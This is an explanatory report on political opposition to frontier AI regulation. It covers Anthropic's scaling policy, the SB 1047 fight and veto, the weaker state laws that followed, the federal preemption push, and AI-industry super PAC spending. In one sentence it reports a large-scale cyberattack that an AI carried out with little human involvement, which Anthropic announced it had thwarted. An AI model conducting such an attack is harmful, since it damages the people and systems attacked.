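# Industry and accelerationist opposition to AI regulation as a reason to doubt that governments will act

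## The argument: why political opposition matters to AI companies' safety plans

Opposition to AI regulation from technology companies, investors and advocates of faster development is a common reason for doubting that governments will impose binding rules on the companies building the most capable AI. This doubt matters for safety plans because some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have plans that count on regulation, which keep risk low only if governments later bind all developers. If the rules never come, or come too weak or too late, such a plan fails even if the company keeps every promise in it.

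The dispute is mostly American. Its main episodes so far are the fight over the California bill SB 1047, a campaign in 2025 and 2026 to override state AI laws and elect allies, and the decision by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. The campaign worked partly through Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

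### Why a company would wait for the state

Guarding a model against theft, testing it for dangerous abilities and delaying its release until the safeguards are ready all cost money. Delay probably costs the most, because an unreleased model earns nothing while competitors sell theirs. A rival that skips these steps can spend the savings on its next model. A developer that believes the danger is real can lower the risk from its own systems by being cautious. But if it stops while others continue, a less worried developer will still build the dangerous system, perhaps some months later. Meanwhile, the cautious firm will have lost revenue, staff and whatever influence it had over the rest of the industry.

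If a law requires every company to take the same precautions, no company can gain a lead by skipping them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the thinking behind company safety policies. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that voluntary action by companies "isn't enough" and that regulation was the most realistic approach if the risk is large. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, also judge the collective action problem to be real. But they argue that a pause by one firm might have credibly signalled danger and moved others to act, and that a firm that thinks only regulation can solve the problem ought to push for it harder than Anthropic does.

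### The 2023 design of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first of its kind. Version 1.0, dated September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely copied from laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level (Anthropic, 2023). The company would test a model in training after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) and also every three months. If a model came close to the next level before the matching safeguards existed, Anthropic would pause training until they did. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

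Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. It envisaged substantially loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

Read literally, that is a promise to stop alone, without any government involvement. But governments matter to what stopping alone would achieve. When Anthropic (2023) announced the policy, it hoped that other laboratories would adopt the standard and start a "race to the top", and that policymakers would take inspiration from it. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped design the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week later, METR said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and proposed a clause for the case where cautious developers slow down and incautious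 ones do not. Under this clause, a developer could keep scaling if it believed the risk from others' scaling was unacceptably high and had exhausted its other options, "including advocating intensively for regulatory action". It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe, and keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

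Anthropic's first version had nothing so broad. The second came closer. Williams and Freund recount that under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent ones. If it did, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, has since described three goals. The policies were meant to bring some urgency to work on safeguards by giving developers a public target they would be embarrassed to miss, to test practices that lawmakers could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks and how to reduce them. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practice would become a floor for regulation if political will turned out strong, but thought it might be the best anyone would get if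 political will turned out weak. That hope was partly met. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with similar frameworks, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. Outsiders could hardly have guessed this, since Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Either way, the plan relied on regulation for its largest aim, which was to keep risk low across the industry. A public target and a shared understanding of the risks can do some good without any law, but the larger aim also depends on other developers, and only governments could compel the unwilling ones.

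### The opponents

Andreessen Horowitz is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI start-ups. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen gave the best-known statement of accelerationism, the view that developers should build AI as fast as possible and that rules slowing it do more harm than good. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so any slowing of AI means more people die, and he calls letting such deaths happen "a form of murder". The manifesto cites nuclear power as a precedent, because Andreessen thinks the precautionary principle stifled it and did the world lasting harm. It also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2 percent of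 the value they create, which would mean that the public would lose the most from delay.

That argument is serious but one-sided. The manifesto lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" and doesn't weigh any estimate of that risk against the lives saved (Andreessen had disputed the danger itself in an earlier essay). Its list of enemies also includes regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they govern, for example by shutting out smaller rivals. Andreessen's firm backs small companies, so opposing regulatory capture serves its financial interest as well as its principles. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that he had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and would be a star guest at Schumer's next forum on AI.

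Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a more specific stake because it released the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make a trained model work, for anyone to download and modify. A law that makes developers responsible for what others do with modified copies of their models would most burden companies that release their weights.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, opposes such rules on scientific grounds as well. He argues that current language models are far from human-level intelligence, that fears of extinction are premature, and that regulating research rather than products would leave a few large firms in control of the technology.

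### From opposition to a failed plan

Critics of plans that count on regulation reason roughly as follows.

1. The plan keeps catastrophic risk low only if binding rules cover every frontier developer.
2. The rules do their job only if a law passes, demands enough, and takes effect before the dangerous systems exist.
3. Organised opponents with a great deal of money do not want such a law.
4. Opponents of this kind can usually block a law, weaken it or delay it.
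5. So a law that passes, demands enough and arrives in time is unlikely.
6. So the plan will probably not keep risk low.

To show that the company should drop the plan, critics would also need to name a better one, because a plan that is unlikely to work may still be better than the alternatives.

Political opposition can block, weaken or delay AI regulation. A blocked bill fails publicly, in committee, on the floor or by a governor's veto. Amendments can weaken a bill by replacing a duty to prevent harm with a duty to publish a policy, or by reducing a penalty until a large firm can ignore it. Delay can come from a late start date, a lawsuit or an unkept promise of federal action. Because AI changes so quickly, a good law that takes effect three years late may do little good.

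Suppose, for illustration, that a law has a 0.7 chance of passing, a 0.4 chance of being strong enough if it passes, and a 0.5 chance of taking effect in time if it is both. A plan that depends on the law then works with probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14. If opponents halve only the chance that the law is strong enough, that probability falls to 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07, even though the law is as likely to pass as before.

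Concessions may also make a bill easier to pass. If the weaker version passes with probability 0.9, the product is 0.09, so more laws pass than in the original case but the plan is still worse off. Counting the bills that opponents kill would not capture this effect. Opponents can also spread their pressure across all three factors. Cutting each of the original figures by a quarter lowers the product to about 0.06.

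The same arithmetic also gives critics a reason to be careful about blaming opponents of regulation. The plan's odds were already poor at 0.14, and the example doesn't show that lobbying was the cause. Slow legislatures and legislators who doubt the danger could also explain them. To blame the opponents, critics would have to show how much they changed each number.

### Does organised money win?

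In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason to expect that opponents of this kind will usually get their way. When a policy costs a few firms a lot and benefits millions of people a little each, the firms organise and the millions mostly do not, because each person gains too little to justify the effort and will benefit anyway if others do the work. Frontier AI fits this pattern well, since a handful of companies and investors would bear the cost of a strict law, while everyone would share the benefit of a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe.

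That explains who organises, but not who wins. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues tried to measure who wins in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They distrusted studies of famous fights, so they drew a random sample of the issues lobbyists in Washington work on. They picked organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates that clinical social workers could charge for patients in nursing facilities. The team grouped the participants into 214 "sides" by the outcome each wanted, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed the issues for about four years.

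Money predicted very little about which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 percent. One reason is that rich and poor groups were often on the same side, as when telephone companies recruited consumer groups to fight an excise tax. Another is that when one side mobilises heavily, its opponents tend to mobilise too. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a very lopsided contest.

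Money seemed to matter more, though, when one side had much more of it than the other. Better-resourced defenders of existing policy kept it on six of seven issues, while better-resourced challengers won change on five of twelve. In the team's statistical model, moving a defending side from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised its chance of keeping the policy in place for two years from 76 to 94 percent. The same move raised a challenger's chance of success from 17 to 32 percent. Both effects had faded by the fourth year.

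Defending existing policy was the larger advantage. Policy had not changed at all on almost seven issues in ten after two years, and on six in ten after four. The White House also had more influence than the lobbies. Existing policy had an 88 percent chance of surviving two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance when it was.

For AI, this supports the critics' conclusion but changes the reason for it. Opponents of a new law have good odds because they are defending the status quo, and they would still have good odds with far less money. It also implies that their odds worsen when they try to change policy, as they do when they campaign for preemption (a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject) after a state has passed a law.

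The results also offer some evidence that opposition delays policy, but less that it weakens policy. Lobbying on 62 of the issues went on for at least six years, a very long time in frontier AI. Where policy did change over the four years, Baumgartner and colleagues coded the change as significant more than twice as often as modest, which is not what one would expect if opponents routinely weakened the laws they failed to stop. However, the coding would miss cases where advocates had already reduced their demands before the interviews began.

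Other research attributes more influence to money. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that the positions of a top tier of interest groups do influence policy. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests the findings can be reconciled if total spending on the two sides cancels out while a few entrenched groups still get their way. But Baumgartner and colleagues found that sides that included groups from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies were no more successful than others. In 17 of the cases, those groups were fighting one another.

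Business's success in lobbying seems to depend on whether anyone opposes it. In *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015) re-examined the 98 issues and found that business did much better than other advocates when nobody opposed it, succeeding 89 percent of the time after four years. Business does face opposition on AI regulation as a whole. But few people may be willing to fight over details such as the definition of a covered model or the date a duty begins, and changes to these can take away much of a law's force.

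The evidence is also old, since the fieldwork ended in 2002, eight years before court rulings made super PACs possible. The study counted campaign contributions, but its data include nothing closely comparable to the unlimited election spending of a committee like Leading the Future. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have themselves reopened the question of whether the findings still hold, in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*.

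## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

California's SB 1047 is the closest thing to a direct test of the critics' argument. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have put binding safety duties on frontier developers. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it.

### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

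The bill required a developer, before training such a model, to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with only limited redactions. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million of damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a largely unsupervised model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it; or something comparably grave. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it only for training, testing and legal compliance. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

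The attorney general would enforce these requirements in civil court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

The bill would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models, though it did not require developers to apply for a licence. The ban resembles the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, but it would have applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

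### The case against it

Opponents' main objection was that the bill should have regulated the misuse of models, not their development. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wanted "zero liability at the model layer". In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) argued that American law has mostly left software developers alone until they sell something, and credited this approach for the industry's success. The firm added that building a bioweapon is already a crime.

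Punishing misusers seems right for fraud or deepfakes, because the police can find the culprit and a penalty may deter the next one. It works much less well for mass casualties. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which covered the bill from its supporters' side, asked whether a terrorist group that fine-tunes an open model would comply with California regulations. And if a model does the damage on its own, there is no misuser to punish.

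The objection about start-ups begins with the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Midha argued that algorithms improve so fast that much smaller models would soon match a model trained with that much computing, so any fixed threshold would go out of date. a16z pointed out that some start-ups already raise more than $100 million to train models, and that they cannot afford the "armies of lawyers" large companies have. The bill's $100 million minimum partly answers the objection, because cheaper computing would not by itself bring small developers under the law, but it does not make computing power a good measure of danger.

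Open-source developers had more to fear. In a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the signatories conceded that the bill would ban no existing open model but called it a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing their models if they had to answer for everything others did with them. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year, according to a CalMatters story republished by Local News Matters. Chinese open models took the lead even without SB 1047.

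Finally, opponents said the harms were unproven. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group writing with seven other organisations, called them "entirely theoretical" and correctly noted that nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause a mass-casualty event. Wiener told KQED that people already try to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the only question in the bill was whether AI should make it easier. A more serious problem with the objection is that nobody could prove a catastrophic harm by this standard until the catastrophe had happened.

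### LeCun and the charge of regulatory capture

LeCun makes the most sweeping case for open source. While still at Meta, he called it "incredibly arrogant" for leading companies to think only they could develop AI safely, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

LeCun criticized Anthropic in November 2025, after the company announced that it had thwarted a large-scale cyberattack that AI carried out without substantial human intervention. When Senator Chris Murphy responded to the announcement with alarm, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," in a post quoted in Rogelberg's *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (2026). LeCun said these people were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had made a similar accusation,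 according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that builds models meant to predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. His language has since become sharper. In a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called the dangers "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the 15th century. Much of the speech was about democracy. LeCun said that cultural and political diversity will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies supply the assistants through which everyone gets information, and that most countries can avoid this only with open models.

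The same month, after the US government blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models, LeCun put his position more briefly: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). By October he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "deluded", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In November he wrote that Amodei had always hyped the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal" (Faisal, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, 2026).

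Amodei says he has "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models. But Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI all signed an industry letter defending open models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence of motive. LeCun also has a stake in the dispute, since his company is committed to open source.

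SB 1047 doesn't fit the regulatory capture argument well, because OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it even though they were among the companies best placed to absorb its costs. LeCun also granted in the UN speech that current models can invent new things in coding and mathematics, which weakens his view of the danger because much of cyberattack is coding.

### The campaign

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, over three times as many as supported it, according to a legislative tally cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Andreessen Horowitz was the loudest opponent. Garrison Lovely and a co-author write in *Lies and deception*, an article strongly hostile to the firm, that it hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Midha used the firm's podcast to urge Californians to call their Assembly members.

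Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, circulated a letter that more than 130 founders signed. Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote to lawmakers, and Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. OpenAI asked Newsom not to sign, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI so that companies would not face differing state laws (Brice 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress also wrote to the governor, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, separately opposed the bill.

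Some of these opponents were repeating one another. Lovely and a co-author trace a claim about open-source models to an op-ed by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up Andreessen Horowitz had funded. Pelosi then cited Li and the members of Congress, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the same members. A governor who judged the opposition by the number of letters could easily have mistaken these for independent judgments.

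However, Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union and more than a hundred employees of leading AI companies backed the bill. Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians favoured it by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose neutral wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, so the campaign against it did not persuade most legislators.

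### Checking the claims against the text

Several of the campaign's best-known claims were false. Midha said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for the hazards the bill listed. The version then before the legislature required "reasonable assurance", which it specified did not mean certainty, and the final version required only "reasonable care". The members of Congress wrote that companies would have to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the final text required companies only to "consider" it. Y Combinator's letter warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury requires a deliberate lie. a16z then argued more persuasively that executives would have to swear to guesses about vague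 risks. The final text contains no perjury oath.

The "kill switch" claim was that open-source developers would have to be able to shut down copies of their models running on other people's computers. The bill's final text applies the shutdown requirement only to models and copies that the developer controls.

Yet opponents were right about some things, including Meta's main concern. The bill would have extended a developer's duty of care to copies that others had modified, and required its tests to account for modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot stop others from removing its safeguards. It would therefore have had to show that the model was reasonably safe without them, while a closed developer could rely on controlling access.

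Wiener was not always accurate either. He wrote that the bill applied only to companies doing business in California, but the final definition of a developer contains no such limit, an omission a16z had complained about in the earlier draft. He also wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, but the final text also allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety.

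### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it singled out models by cost and size, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities.

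Newsom agreed with only part of the campaign's case. He shared Andreessen Horowitz's preference for regulating uses of AI and its fear of harming innovation, but his point about small models was the opposite of the campaign's worry that the law would reach too many of them. He also rejected two of the opponents' arguments, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

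The campaign probably raised the odds of a veto, but nobody can say by how much. Fortune (2024) called Andreessen Horowitz's effort a "winning crusade". Astral Codex Ten doubts that the firm had the most political clout among the opponents and points to Ron Conway, an investor and one of Newsom's biggest donors, who apparently lobbied against the bill. Newsom himself had said that such a decision "depends on who the last person on the call was", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), which suggests lobbying could have swayed him. But he had already warned against over-regulation at a symposium in May, before Midha's appeal and the letter from Congress, and he might have vetoed the bill unprompted to protect his state's leading industry.

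The effect of industry opposition on the bill's text is somewhat easier to see. The final bill dropped both the perjury oath and a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had also asked for the regulator to be removed, so some of the weakening came from a company open to having a law. The trade groups acknowledged that the amendments were made in good faith but still demanded a veto.

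### What passed instead

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, a transparency law that requires developers to publish safety policies and report incidents but does not let the state block a model. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* reported that Wiener was still negotiating with tech opponents in August 2025. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

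New York's RAISE Act began as something stronger. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a lobbying blitz for a veto, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the rest close to SB 53. (Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, later became a target of Leading the Future.)

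Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Opponents had found few votes there, and the bill passed both houses nearly unanimously (CBS News, *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*). The law follows the template of the other two but also requires a yearly independent audit, which California had twice failed to enact and which is the first such requirement in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also bars local governments in Illinois from regulating AI themselves (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its penalties and starting dates appear below (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

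| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
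| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million, a hundred times the maximum in any of the three laws that followed. Those laws put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's sales. The revenue threshold also spares small rivals most of the burden, which is evidence against the claim that large companies wrote these rules to shut them out.

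Opponents blocked a law only once. The delay to transparency rules was modest, since California enacted them a year after the veto. Audits were delayed longer and will start two years later than SB 1047 proposed, and only in Illinois. The clearest pattern is that bills got weaker. In both California and New York, the ban on releasing dangerous models was dropped between the first strong bill and the law that took effect, much as in the earlier calculation, where weakening a bill wins it votes. The governors had their own reasons for preferring the milder versions, so lobbying doesn't fully explain the change.

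The surviving laws still have force. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework", and Illinois shows that later states can add duties that earlier ones gave up. SB 53 also lets the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety plan, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the developer writes the plan and may loosen it if it publishes the change and its reasons. Under all three statutes, each developer still decides for itself when a model is too dangerous to release, so a company that waits for the law to hold back its rivals would be leaving that decision to them.

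## The campaign to override state laws and elect allies, 2025 to 2026

The industry had reason to oppose even the weaker state laws. A company that sells its models across the country has to follow every state's rules, and any state can add a stricter one, as Illinois did with audits. Congress could remove this problem by passing a single law that preempts state rules. From 2025, opponents of the state laws pushed for preemption, and some also built a large election fund to influence who would vote on it in Congress.

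### Preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried that children and artists would lose protection. The editor of an AI policy newsletter then wrote that AI safety advocates kept "losing every single major policy fight". Less than 24 hours later, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn had abandoned the deal and the moratorium had no chance of passing. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. That vote overstates the opposition to preemption, because even Cruz voted against the moratorium once it was certain to fail.

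Republican leaders tried again that autumn to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law, so the laws in California and New York stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

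The White House also pressured individual legislators. It urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

By the summer of 2026 the argument was mostly about what states would get in return for having their laws overridden. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". The most serious attempt at a trade is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would pair federal rules for frontier AI with some preemption. Its prospects looked doubtful at the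 time, as the title of Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* suggests. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no preemption law, and the Democrats who take over in January are less keen on one.

The administration, the House leadership and much of the industry all pushed for preemption, but the state laws have so far survived for a year and a half. That is less success for the campaign than the findings of Baumgartner and colleagues on White House influence would predict.

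### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto says it wants a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI", and he denies that it opposes state laws as such. The group argues that rapid development under light rules is crucial for the economy and for the race against China. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks its backers were mainly reacting to Anthropic's support for state legislation (quoted in Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026).

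*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Smaller donors include the AI search company Perplexity, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and Ron Conway, the investor who apparently lobbied Newsom against SB 1047. The network has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

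It copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake built up an enormous fund, punished candidates who wanted strict regulation, and gave money to actual or potential allies in both parties. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat, and Congress later passed a major law the industry wanted on stablecoins (digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar). Fairshake also spreads smaller sums among candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards friends and makes its success rate look impressive. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculates that in 2026 it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

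Published figures for Leading the Future's wealth vary a good deal because they measure different things.

- **Promised or planned.** The group started with a war chest of about $100 million, and Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported a plan to spend $125 million on the midterms.
- **Raised by the whole network, by its own account.** It announced $125 million by the end of 2025 and more than $140 million by April 2026.
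- **Federal filings for the main super PAC.** These show $25 million raised in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and about $51 million in cash at the end of March, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PAC had passed $13 million to affiliates during the quarter.

Much less than $140 million reached federal races. Gage, using Transformer's tracker of campaign filings, puts spending by pro-industry super PACs at $27.9 million up to 6 November. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Together, these sums are about a third of what the network said it had raised. Some of the rest went to state-level committees, and some was probably pledged but never paid.

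### A divided industry

Meta set up super PACs in August and September 2025, one for California and another for state races elsewhere. Targeting the states made sense because state legislators were passing AI laws. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas. Meta also spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, more than any other technology company. Anthropic spent $1.01 million and OpenAI spent $920,000 (Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*).

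The other side's money also came largely from the industry. Public First Action, a nonprofit whose leaders include the former congressman Brad Carson, campaigns for AI safety and transparency rules and has three affiliated super PACs. Anthropic gave it $40 million in 2026 on condition that it not use the money for elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network. The condition may matter less than it seems, because Public First Action can use Anthropic's money for public education and save its other donations for politics.

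Carson's group also accepts preemption, but only if Congress first passes a "comprehensive federal approach". So the two networks disagree about how strict the national rules should be and whether states should keep their own laws until those rules exist.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors. The total includes Anthropic's money, so not all of it came from opponents of regulation. By Gage's figures, supporters of regulation spent more in federal races than opponents did, $44.4 million against $27.9 million. The supporters' total includes money from teachers' unions and technology workers who dislike the whole industry, including Anthropic. Baumgartner and colleagues saw the same kind of counter-mobilisation on other issues.

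### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main target. Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. CNBC reports that the group opposed him largely because he had pushed for a more aggressive RAISE Act than the one Hochul signed. The group says it supports the signed version.

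The published totals for the race differ mostly because they cover different groups. All put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at slightly more than $8 million. For spending in his support, Rogelberg reports $19 million from all the pro-safety super PACs, while Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives about $15 million for Public First alone. Sledge's total of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, which would put Public First's share nearer $13 million. Other groups therefore added perhaps $4 million to $6 million, and AI super PACs spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him.

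Bores lost anyway to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies". Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the winner also supported AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supports a moratorium on building data centres, and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

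The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that he came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin supports AI safety laws, so he has an interest in the view that the attacks backfired. Up to $19 million of advertising supporting Bores could explain his rise just as well as a backlash could.

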